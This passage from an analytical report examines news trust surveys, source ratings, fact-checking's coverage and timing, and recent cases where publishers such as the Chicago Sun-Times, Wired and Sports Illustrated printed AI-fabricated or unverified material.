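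But people who do have a preferred source often choose sensibly. In Britain, Germany and Japan, most people who named a source chose a public broadcaster, whether they were on the left or the right. Some very popular papers, including *Bild* in Germany and MailOnline in Britain, were not among the ten outlets people named most often. Similarly, SZ's readers rated their trust in *Bild* at only 0.8 out of 3, compared with 2.8 for Germany's public broadcasters. Many people evidently read outlets they would not rely on to check a fact.

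This is encouraging about readers' judgment, but less encouraging about whether careful publishers benefit from it. *Bild* still earns money from readers who don't trust it, while many people turn to public broadcasters only when something important happens. People can go first to one publisher to check a rumour and still give most of their daily attention to others.

### Trust by country and party

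General trust in news has fallen while AI fakes have become more common. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 37% of people said they trusted news, down from 40% in 2025 and the lowest since the series began in 2015. iMEdD Lab reports that trust dropped by at least five percentage points in 19 of 48 markets. The largest fall was ten points, in the Philippines. The SZ model predicts falling trust as fakes spread, but the survey can't show that AI caused the decline. In Britain and Germany, trust fell by about 15 points between 2015 and 2025, mostly before generative AI was widely available.

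People who distrust news as a whole are less likely to find a publisher they consider reliable, though someone who distrusts most news may still trust one newspaper. The Reuters Institute found that about half of people in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where trust is fairly high, would check a doubtful story with a news outlet. Fewer people would do so in France, Italy and Spain, where trust is lower.

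High trust also does not show that publishers deserve it. In 2025, 68% of Nigerians in the survey, an unusually well-educated sample, trusted the news, slightly more than the 67% in Finland, although the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders says that the Nigerian government interferes significantly with the media. Hungary had the lowest trust of any country surveyed in 2026, at 17%. Much of that distrust was probably justified, given what fact-checkers found in pro-government outlets there. A national average cannot show whether people trust careful publishers more than careless ones, which is what matters for careful publishers.

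In the United States, political events seem to affect trust in the media more than anything publishers do. The polling company Gallup asks Americans every year whether they have at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to Republicans. The 2025 figures below come from *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (Axios, 2025), and the 2026 figures from *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026).

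| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 28% | 33% |
| Democrats | 51% | 50% |
| Republicans | 8% | 22% |

Republicans' trust in the news nearly tripled in a year, while Democrats' hardly changed. American newsrooms are unlikely to have become that much more careful in twelve months, and if they had, Democrats would probably have noticed too. If trust can change this much without any change in how publishers check their stories, the prospect of gaining trust gives publishers little reason to check them carefully.

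Americans also disagree about which outlets to trust. The Reuters Institute found that people on the left most often named CNN as the place to check a doubtful story, while those on the right named Fox News. This may matter little for a story about a flooded high street, which both channels would probably report in much the same way. It matters more for political claims, where people are most likely to want confirmation from their own side.

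### Do source ratings help?

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, runs one of the best-known systems of source ratings. Its journalists score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses its owner. Its browser extension puts a green shield beside links to sites that score 60 or more and a red one beside links to lower-scoring sites. Both CNN and Fox News had green shields in 2020.

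Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension on Americans by paying a randomly chosen group to keep it installed for three to four weeks. In all, 3,337 people completed surveys before and after, and 968 of them also let the researchers see which websites they visited. Nearly everyone in the paid group installed the extension, and 80% passed both checks that it was still running.

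On average, the ratings had no detectable effect. People with the extension visited unreliable sites as often as those without it, trusted the media no more, and were no better at judging ten widely shared claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The samples were large enough to detect even fairly small effects, so this null result is stronger evidence than one from a small study would be.

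The most likely reason is that most people had little to gain. More than 65% of those whose browsing the researchers tracked had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment, so there were no such visits for a red shield to discourage. The sites that people read had an average score of 87.6. This is good news for anyone who wants the public to rely on trusted publishers, because it suggests that most Americans were already getting their online news from reasonably reliable sites without help.

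The ratings may have helped the participants who did need them. Among the tenth with the least reliable reading habits, the average score of the news they read rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks after it. NewsGuard emphasises this result in its account of the study. But a tenth of the sample is only about 97 people, split between two groups, and Aslett and colleagues had not planned the analysis. The larger rise also came after the free trial ended, when the shields no longer showed ratings. The researchers suggest that people had learned which sites to avoid. That is plausible, but the result could also be due to chance.

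In earlier experiments, expert ratings could change how much people believed a made-up article when the rating appeared beside it. But people browsing at home may hardly look at the ratings. The median participant in the NewsGuard study spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where the shields would have been easiest to compare. Publishers' names alone have not reliably protected people from misinformation either, perhaps because few people know much about small websites.

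The experiment took place before anyone could fill a convincing news site with AI-generated articles in an afternoon. NewsGuard's staff rated 2,144 new sites in 2020, so a forger could probably create sites faster than people could rate them. Treating every unrated site as unreliable would again hold back honest newcomers. Publisher ratings also do little about posts from strangers. NewsGuard gave sites such as YouTube and Reddit a grey shield, which means only that users supply the content, so someone who saw the flood picture there would learn nothing from the shield about who posted it.

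## Whether fact-checks arrive in time and change beliefs

Most people who come across the flood picture will see it on a stranger's account, where no source rating applies. A fact-check can help them only if a fact-checker picks that picture, publishes before they see it, and persuades them.

### Coverage, timing and effect

*Coverage* is the share of all views of false material that goes to items somebody eventually checks. *Timing* is the share of those views that comes after the check. *Effect* is the share of false beliefs that the check prevents among people who see it alongside the item. The share of harm averted is then roughly

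coverage × timing × effect.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that false posts get a million views in a month. Items that fact-checkers eventually examine account for 30% of them, or 300,000 views. Half of those views, 150,000, come after the check, and the check halves belief. That does as much good as preventing 75,000 of the million views:

30% × 50% × 50% = 7.5%.

None of these fractions looks very small, but together they mean that fact-checks prevent less than a tenth of the harm. Even if every check convinced everyone who saw it, that share would rise only to 15%, because 85% of views would still happen without a check.

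The product is only a rough guide. It gives the same weight to a false evacuation order as to a fake photo of a celebrity. It also assumes that everyone who sees an item after the check sees the check too, which is reasonable for a label on a post but not for an article on a fact-checker's website. But it leaves out the benefit of correcting people who saw the picture before the check, or of discouraging someone from posting another one.

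### Why a few checks can cover a lot

Fact-checkers can cover a large share of the views that false claims get by checking only a few of the most popular ones. Suppose 1,000 false claims are circulating, and the second most popular gets half as many views as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. Checking the top ten, or 1% of the claims, would then cover 39% of the views. If every claim had the same audience, checking ten would cover only 1% of the views.

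Fact-checkers also have some idea of which accounts to watch. *Too Little, Too Late* (Shahi and Mejova, 2025) followed 500 tweets about the war in Ukraine that fact-checkers had found false or partly false. An account's follower count was the main factor associated with how far its tweets spread. Accounts created after the invasion got about two-thirds fewer retweets on average than older ones. A fact-checker who watches large accounts will therefore catch much of what spreads widely, at least on a platform where follower count matters that much.

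Fact-checkers lose some of this advantage by choosing the same targets. Shahi and Mejova collected 1,010 debunked tweets from 41 organisations in 25 countries, but only 575 remained after they removed duplicates. Some repetition is useful because Spanish readers need checks in Spanish, but the effort that went into the rest could have widened coverage.

AI-generated variants reduce the share of views that ratings cover by more. Suppose someone makes 50 different versions of each of the 1,000 claims, and each version gets an equal share of that claim's views. Ten ratings would cover ten versions of the most popular claim, or about 2.7% of all views, unless the platform's software recognised the other versions. Covering 39% of views again would take 500 ratings. This affects people who rely on labels, since anyone who looks the claim up can still find the answer in one article.

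### How many checks there are, and how late they come

Many fact-checkers add a tag called ClaimReview to their articles so that search engines can recognise them. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted about 38,000 tagged articles in the first five months of 2025, about 6% fewer than in the same months of 2024. That is roughly 250 a day worldwide, or 91,000 a year. The true total must be higher, because some organisations don't use the tag. Meta's EU labels in late 2024 drew on about 150,000 articles, which also suggests a higher total, though some may have been older articles still in use for labels.

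Individual organisations publish far fewer fact-checks. *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (2025) collected 23,786 PolitiFact ratings from 2010 to 2024, or four or five a day from one of the world's best-known fact-checkers. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects as of June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year earlier.

Nobody knows how many false claims circulate, so these counts can't show what share of them gets checked. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues write in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023) that most false narratives are never fact-checked. Coverage may also be narrowing. In IFCN's survey, the share of organisations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% in 2024 to 55.5% in 2025, and the share for public health fell from 95.6% to 86.1%.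 The shares for every other topic in the survey fell too.

Fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear, as Aslett and colleagues note. The one on the fake picture of Gatlinburg came out three days after the Facebook post. Crowd notes on X usually appear within a day or two, but by then about three-quarters of a post's reposts have already happened, according to Slaughter and colleagues' figures. A fact-check that takes three days presumably misses even more of the audience for a post of that kind.

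Some falsehoods last much longer, so even a slow fact-check can appear while they are still spreading. About a quarter of the false tweets that Shahi and Mejova studied were still circulating more than three months after they were first posted. But Twitter rarely acted, and by the time it did, interest had mostly faded. In May 2024, 84% of the tweets were still online.

When a claim recirculates, fact-checkers may have already covered it. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) looked at 1,740 comments in which users replied to misleading posts with a link to a fact-checking site. Half were posted before anyone had proposed a Community Note, and four-fifths before a note was displayed. Many of these users were probably linking to articles about earlier appearances of the same claim. Reusing old fact-checks works well for an old photograph with a new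 caption, but less well for AI-generated pictures, because a forger can make a new one for each event.

### What a check does to people who see it

Three economists writing for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, point out that even accurate fact-checks can fail in two ways. They may be too slow, because false news travels fast, or too late, because people are hard to correct once they believe something. There is strong evidence that fact-checks are too slow, but weaker evidence that they come too late to change people's minds, since most experiments find that corrections work.

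In the broadest test, the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood randomly assigned people in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain to see fact-checks in September and October 2020. George Washington University's *Fact Checks Curtail Misinformation Beliefs* describes the test, which covered 22 fact-checks. On a five-point scale, the fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on average. Seeing the false claims had raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

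The difference between 0.59 and 0.07 suggests that the checks corrected beliefs people already held, as well as undoing the effect of what the experiment had just shown them. A late check can therefore still help someone who saw the flood picture last week, if it reaches them. Three fact-checking organisations helped plan the study and had an obvious interest in the result, but according to Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021), they decided to write it up whatever the outcome.

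Warning labels are shorter than articles and reach people who never visit a fact-checker's site. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most, the reductions were smaller, at 12.9% and 16.7%, but labels still had an effect on the people most likely to believe accusations that fact-checkers are biased. Using an effect of 27.6% instead of 50% lowers the illustrative total from 7.5% to about 4%.

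Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European election campaign. Fact-checks reduced sharing of the statements by about 45%, and the reduction was similar whether people had to see the fact-check or could choose to. Each extra click needed to share a statement also cut sharing substantially, so a platform can slow a false post a little by adding a click, even if no one's beliefs change.

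These studies mostly concern written claims. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on AI-generated images, involving 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one real social media post with a misleading AI image, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed the post's main claim. Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

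The effect of a label depended on its wording. In the first experiment, a label saying only that the image was AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. A label saying that independent fact-checkers had found it false lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations and also made people less likely to say they would share it. In the second experiment, the largest fall in belief, 0.34 standard deviations, came from a label saying both that AI had made the image and that it could mislead people. Software can often label an image as AI-generated automatically by reading a watermark, but someone still has to check whether the event it shows happened.

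### What happened on Facebook

Researchers show fact-checks to the people in their experiments, but on a real platform many people see the falsehood first and never see the check. The best field evidence on professional fact-checking comes from *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with the news agency AFP, the largest fact-checking organisation in the world.

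AFP's fact-checkers propose stories at a daily editorial meeting, and only some of those stories get a published check. Cagé and colleagues recorded the proposals from December 2021 to June 2023 so they could compare the change in a story's circulation after a check with the change for similar stories that were never checked. Posts rated false got Meta's usual labels and reduced distribution, according to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*.

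Fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation by about 8%. The whole reduction came from stories rated "False", so the milder ratings seem not to have affected how far a story spread. AFP did not choose its stories at random, and if it favoured those about to spread widely, the true effect could be larger.

An 8% reduction is much smaller than the reductions in the experiments, and delay could explain most of the difference. If labels and demotion cut sharing by a quarter, a total reduction of 8% would mean that about a third of the sharing happened after the check. Crowd notes on X have an effect of similar size over a post's whole life. These figures account for the delay and effect of checks, but not for false stories that are never checked. If checked stories made up 30% of all views of false material, an 8% reduction in their circulation would reduce the total by only 2.4%.

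But the checks also changed what people did next, which the product leaves out. Publishing a fact-check more than doubled the rate at which people deleted posts about the story, and users whose posts had appeared in checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later. Crowd notes don't seem to improve users' later behavior in the same way. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, corrected users' later posts got about 55% fewer reposts in the first week, with a wide margin of error, but there was no clear reduction over four weeks. Meta restricts accounts that repeatedly share false content, while a note on X carries no such penalty, so Meta's penalties may have deterred users more than the corrections did.

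### Doubt that spreads to true news

Warnings about falsehoods can also make people doubt true things. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook, then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

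In the United States, a fact-check that focused on the politician behind a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. A version that focused on the claim itself lowered belief in false statements by 0.37 points without significantly affecting belief in true ones. In Poland, by contrast, the claim-focused version was the one that increased doubt about true statements, so changing the focus does not reliably prevent this side effect. None of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant.

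If 95% of the news people see is true, as Acerbi and colleagues assume, each point of lost belief in true news counts nineteen times as much as a point gained on false news. On that assumption, the American fact-check about the politician, with a loss of 0.11 and a gain of 0.35, did almost six times as much harm as good. Hoes and colleagues make the same argument in general terms.

That calculation probably understates the value of fact-checking, because it assumes that the doubt extends to everything people read and lasts as long as the benefit. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. Fact-checks were also the only one of the three approaches to make Americans better at telling true statements from false ones. In all three countries, most of the interventions had no effect on trust in institutions such as the press.

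The case for general lessons about AI is weaker. In *Echoes of Doubt*, some of the 897 Canadian participants watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and an image generator could produce a fake story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. All participants then judged four real news items and four AI-generated ones. The video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, with no sign that the increase was limited to the fakes, and viewers became no better at telling the two apart. A fact-check of the flood picture at least lets people know which picture to disbelieve, whereas the video gave viewers a reason to doubt all eight items.

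Labels that describe how something was made can also make people doubt true information. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that this label made people doubt headlines even when they were true or a human had written them, because people assumed that AI had done all the work. But the labels did not reduce trust in news or journalists in general.

Labels may also make unlabelled falsehoods more believable, because people may assume that someone has checked the posts without a warning. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a review of research on corrections, describes experiments that found this "implied truth effect". The effect matters most when coverage is low. In the illustration, 15% of views came with a check. If labels cut belief by 27.6% in those cases, a rise of only about 5% in belief across the other 85% would cancel the benefit.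 However, real feeds contain few labels, and people who rarely see one have little reason to assume that an unlabelled post has been checked.

One remedy is to confirm true claims as well as debunk false ones. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Olympics, then questioning them again after the Games. Fact-checks of true statements improved people's judgments by 0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations, a very large effect for this kind of research, and the improvement lasted.

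The same experiment found no sign that debunking a falsehood made people believe it more, which critics of fact-checking have often feared. Debunking did make people slightly more likely to think that *others* believed the falsehood, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Confirming more true claims would leave fact-checkers less time for falsehoods, but it could be worthwhile when people are dismissing genuine photographs of a flood as AI-generated.

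### When people check for themselves

The Reuters Institute's survey found that many people check doubtful stories with a search engine. The Columbia Journalism Review describes interviews in which Americans who distrusted the news still used it as a starting point for their own research on Google.

In five experiments, Aslett and colleagues asked Americans to judge whether popular recent articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online. Because most of the articles were too new for published fact-checks, six professional fact-checkers rated them at the same time, and their most common answer counted as the truth. The table gives the effect of searching in percentage points.

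| Experiment | When people judged the articles | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Within 48 hours, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | After 3 to 6 months, before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | COVID-19 articles within 72 hours, before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
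| 5 | Within 72 hours, with searching compulsory | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in all five experiments. In the first and last, which compared people who searched with people who didn't, searching increased belief in true articles at least as much, so it didn't make people clearly better or worse at telling true articles from false ones. In the other three, the same people judged each article before and after searching, and their belief in false articles rose more than their belief in true ones. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

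The likely cause is a *data void*, a subject on which a search engine has little reliable material. In the fifth experiment, software recorded people's Google results. Searches about false articles led 38% of people to at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a good share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison only suggests a cause, because people who get poor results may differ in other ways.

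Part of the problem was how people searched. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those brought up an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included the word "engineered" brought up unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" never did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to copy the headline.

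In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after the search. Aslett and colleagues, whose samples were much larger, found the opposite in their fourth experiment, which was also about COVID-19. The results may differ because reliable sites had already answered the videos' claims, whereas new articles often make claims that nobody has yet examined.

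The third experiment is the most worrying for fact-checkers, because searching still increased belief in the same false articles months later, after fact-checks had had time to accumulate. A fact-check also has to turn up when someone searches using the rumour's words. Fact-checkers could make this more likely by putting a hoax's distinctive phrases in their headlines. Newspapers can help without checking the hoax, since an ordinary report that the river stayed within its banks gives a search engine something reliable to show.

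### Have AI tools made fact-checkers faster?

AI tools could improve coverage and timing if they let fact-checkers work faster. So far, the evidence that fact-checkers use these tools is much stronger than the evidence that the tools save them time. In IFCN's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI into their work by 2025, and another 27.7% had tried it without adopting it. Organisations also complained of a lack of reliable tools (44.5%) and poor support for languages other than English (36.5%). The survey did not measure how long a check takes.

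The number of tagged articles fell while AI use was spreading, so output has not visibly risen. The tools may still have helped, because many organisations cut staff in 2025 and might have published even less without AI. The reply times of chatbots that issue their own verdicts don't show how quickly a professional can finish an investigation.

The possible gain depends on which part of the delay AI shortens. If a check takes ten hours, including four hours of searching and translation, and AI halves those four, the article comes out two hours sooner. That could matter for a flood picture that gets most of its views in one day, but much less if the picture had circulated for two days before the fact-checker noticed it. In that case, software that spotted popular claims earlier might save more time than software that helped investigate them.

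## Whether reputable publishers still check before they publish

A fact-check of the flood picture usually comes after most of the picture's audience has seen it. A picture desk can avoid that delay by rejecting the picture, but only if someone on the desk examines it. Readers can't see whether anyone did, and several well-known publishers have recently printed material that nobody had properly checked.

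### What checking involves now

Checking starts when an editor decides whether to commission an article. If a stranger pitches it, the editor now has to find out whether the writer exists. The *Ottawa Citizen* published three opinion pieces by an apparently invented author and now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photograph, Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running record of AI failures for the British trade paper Press Gazette. Some editors also search for the proposed interviewees before they agree to a story. One told writers to supply identification from their interviewees, according to Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*.

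An editor works on the submitted draft, and at publications with a research desk, a checker may review the facts separately. The technology magazine *Wired* says first-time contributors should generally get both a full fact-check and a second edit from someone more senior.

Some broadcasters employ specialists to check pictures and video. BBC Verify had about 60 journalists when it started in 2023. Policy Circle notes that Australia's public broadcaster has since set up a similar team, ABC Verify, to replace a fact-checking unit it ran with a university. Large newspapers still get pictures wrong. In May 2026, *The Sun*, *The Telegraph*, the *Mirror* and the *Mail* mistook an AI-generated image of Thai police officers in drag for a real photograph.

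Editors can revise a book extensively without checking whether its quotations are real. Rosenbaum (2026) says in *I wrote The Future of Truth* that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that he later discovered 26 faulty quotations.

AI detection software is a poor substitute for checking an article by phone. *Wired* ran a suspicious article through two AI detectors, and both judged that a human had probably written it, but the article turned out to be fabricated.

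Checking also takes time that some publications no longer allow. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a business news site where one person writes more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to find, write and check each one.

### The summer reading list

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* included a 64-page summer supplement with a list of recommended novels. More than half of the books did not exist, although the list attributed them to real authors such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had run the same supplement three days earlier.

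Three organisations could have caught the mistake. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, used AI and admitted that he did not check the results. He was working for King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. Bauder (2025) reports in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was not clear who there was responsible for editing his work. Nobody at the *Sun-Times* or its owner reviewed the supplement. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the owner said they had "falsely made the assumption" that a newspaper publisher would have an editorial process. The *Sun-Times* had recently cut its editorial staff by 20% (Axios, *Sun-Times fallout*, 2025), but the cuts probably don't explain the failure, because the paper had not reviewed these supplements in the past.

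A book podcaster noticed the list and posted about it on Threads, where other users spread the story, according to Miller (2025), *Sun-Times in AI flap*. The technology news site 404 Media then looked at the rest of the supplement and found an article about hammocks that quoted a University of Colorado professor of leisure studies, whom the site could not trace. Readers were less likely to catch that error because few people know who works in that field there.

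King Features dropped Buscaglia. The *Sun-Times* did not charge subscribers for the edition, removed the supplement from its digital version, and promised to hold material it buys from outside to its own editorial standards and label it clearly.

### The freelance author nobody could trace

In May 2025, *Wired* published a feature under the byline Margaux Blanchard about couples who married inside video games such as Minecraft. Neither the people it quoted nor any journalist of that name appears to exist. *Wired* later admitted that the story had not had a proper fact-check or a senior edit.

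An editor at *Wired* became suspicious of Blanchard when she could not supply the details that the accounts system needed to pay her and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. *Wired* withdrew the article about two weeks after publishing it, but told readers only that the piece did not meet its editorial standards. By then, other outlets had repeated the story.

The vague note did not warn other publishers. *Business Insider* had published two of Blanchard's personal essays in April, and they stayed online until August. That month she offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called *Dispatch*, a report from a Colorado town named Gravemont. He could find no such town and alerted Press Gazette, which found her work in at least six publications (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*). *Business Insider* removed the essays within two and a half hours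 of Press Gazette's enquiry. If *Wired* had said in May that it had published a fabrication, and named the author, other editors could have searched their archives three months earlier.

*Business Insider* then investigated its other contributors and removed 38 essays in all. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* reported that the earliest essay in the later batch dated from April 2024. Some authors had changed the number and sex of their children from one essay to the next. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online and would have taken an editor a minute, showed that one author's supposed family photograph came from another newspaper.

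*Business Insider* pays only $200 to $300 for such essays, so even an hour of checking would noticeably raise the cost of each. The direct losses were small, but the affair forced the site to announce stricter verification. *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025) reproduces a memo in which the editor-in-chief said the investigation had found no such problems in news articles or videos.

### Invented product reviewers

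*Sports Illustrated* had a more basic failure in 2023, when its website carried product reviews by authors who apparently did not exist. Each had a friendly biography, and the news site Futurism found the portrait of one, "Drew Ortiz", for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. When Futurism asked about the authors, they disappeared from the magazine's site without explanation.

The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, had bought the reviews from a company called AdVon Commerce. Bauder (2023) reports in *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors* that AdVon assured the magazine that humans had written and edited them, but that an unnamed person at the magazine told Futurism that AI had produced some of the content. Either way, nobody at the magazine had checked that its reviewers were real people. In *Authenticity In The AI Content Era Will Not Come Cheap*,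 Vincent considers the false authorship worse than the use of AI, because readers expect a reviewer to have tried the product.

Arena ended the partnership and removed the reviews. It also dismissed its chief executive and three other senior managers within weeks. But Morris (2023) notes in *Sports Illustrated publisher fires its CEO* that Arena attributed the chief executive's dismissal to efficiency and revenue and did not mention AI. The company had just announced the sale of a majority stake, so the dismissals are poor evidence of the scandal's consequences.

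### Whose name goes on an AI-assisted story

The 2026 dispute at McClatchy is over the chain's plan to put reporters' names on AI-written versions of their stories unless their contracts prevent it. An editor gives the company's AI tool a published article and chooses up to five target audiences, and the tool writes new versions of between 200 and 1,500 words. In one case it cut a story about supermarket weighing scales from nearly 1,100 words to 212. McClatchy requires a person to review what the tool writes, but the dispute is about whether the reporter named on the article did that review.

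TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* reports that the wording of credits on AI-produced stories depends on union contracts. The *Miami Herald* says it produced such a story "using AI based on original work by" the reporter. The *Sacramento Bee* names an editor because more than 30 of its journalists withheld their bylines. A manager said reporters' names would show "authority" to Google. In April, McClatchy, which owns both papers, stopped automatically adding an AI notice to one type of article designed for Google's recommendations.

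McClatchy reasonably defends some of these articles by saying that reporters in Wichita and Raleigh rewrote the drafts so heavily that they chose to sign them. A reporter who has reworked a draft can fairly vouch for it. But in September 2026, while a government reporter at Cleveland.com was on her honeymoon, the site, which belongs to another company, put her name on an article that she had neither written nor read, and so could not vouch for.

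McClatchy's own journalists raised the alarm. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) reports that they noticed AI-made lists that sometimes got details slightly wrong, but there is no sign of fabrication on the scale of the reading list. So far the consequences for the company have mostly been labour disputes. Unions at several papers filed grievances, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI* reports that all seven journalists at the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania asked for union recognition. In May, staff at four papers in Washington state went on strike for a day over pay and AI, among other complaints (West, 2026, *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*).

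### Relying on someone else's check

In most of these cases, a publisher assumed that somebody else had done the checking. The *Sun-Times* trusted King Features, and *Sports Illustrated* trusted AdVon. Blanchard used her earlier articles as credentials, as did "Daniel Robson", the apparently invented author who fooled the *Ottawa Citizen* and placed more than two dozen pieces in Canadian outlets. The editor of one, *Policy Options*, called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential".

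Suppose three publishers consider the same bogus author in turn, and a proper check catches four out of five such authors. If all three check independently, the author gets past all of them once in 125 attempts, compared with once in five if the second and third rely on the first. Editors who rely on an earlier publisher are using source-level vetting, just as their readers do, and it works no better than that publisher's check.

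Publishers can also fail to check material when it comes from a regular supplier. The *Port St Joe Star*, a Florida weekly, published a column on the Iran war without verifying its author because the text came from a think tank that regularly supplied the paper with articles. OpenAI later traced the column to a campaign run from Iran. The campaign had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven false names.

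### Who finds the errors

People outside the publications brought other recent failures to light. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article after the engineer it quoted said the words were not his. An AI tool had made them up, and the site dismissed the reporter, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*. *Science* magazine published a news story by someone impersonating a real freelance journalist, Caroline Williams. Its editors had communicated with the impostor only by email, and the magazine discovered the impersonation three months later, when its staff saw Williams's warnings online. *The New York Times* learned from a reader that one of its book reviews resembled an earlier one in *The Guardian*. The reviewer had used an AI tool that copied material from the *Guardian* review, according to Tobitt.

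| Publisher | Missing check | Who found the problem | Time before it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chicago Sun-Times* | Any review of a bought-in supplement | A book podcaster | 2 days |
| *Wired* | Full fact-check and senior edit | Its own editors, through a payment query | About 2 weeks |
| *Business Insider* (Blanchard's essays) | The author's identity | An editor elsewhere, then Press Gazette | 4 months |
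| *Sports Illustrated* | Whether its reviewers existed | Futurism | Unknown |
| Ars Technica | Comparing quotations with their source | The man it misquoted | 2 days at most |
| *The New York Times* | Comparing the review with earlier ones | A reader | About 2 months |
| *Science* | The author's identity | The journalist being impersonated | 3 months |

Only *Wired* found its own error, and it did so after publication. Readers, rivals, the trade press and the victims found the others. This is strong evidence that publishers need outside scrutiny, but weaker evidence that they need professional fact-checking services, which found none of these errors. That may be partly because fact-checkers look for claims that are spreading widely, whereas a fake freelance journalist is a natural story for a trade paper.

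The table also leaves out mistakes that publishers caught in time. *The Grind*, a small Toronto magazine, delayed an issue after its editors realised they had commissioned several AI-written articles. Errors that nobody has found are missing too. An invented interviewee can't complain the way a misquoted engineer can, which is probably why some of *Business Insider*'s essays stayed up for more than a year.

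### Peer review as a second test

Academic journals check more formally than newspapers. Before accepting a paper, a journal's editor usually asks two or three researchers in the same field to assess it, a process called *peer review*. Reviewers judge whether the methods and conclusions make sense, but they seldom repeat the work or see the original data, and they generally assume the authors are honest.

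*Paper mills* exploit that assumption by producing fake or worthless research papers and selling places on their author lists. *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (Van Noorden, 2023) reports that the year's total was a record and that more than 8,000 of the retractions were from Hindawi, a publisher owned by the American company Wiley. Many of these papers had appeared in special issues, for which guest editors choose the papers, so Hindawi had in effect handed part of its checking to outsiders, as the *Sun-Times* did. Hindawi's editors and independent fraud researchers had noticed incoherent text and irrelevant references. Wiley stopped using the Hindawi name and expected to lose $35 million to $40 million in revenue that financial year, a far larger loss than any known for the newspapers above.

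A record number of retractions can mean more fraud or better detection. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years and the number of retractions every 3.3 years. At those rates, the number of suspected fakes more than quadruples in the time it takes retractions to double. The estimate is based largely on papers from before ChatGPT, so paper mills did not need generative AI to get past reviewers.

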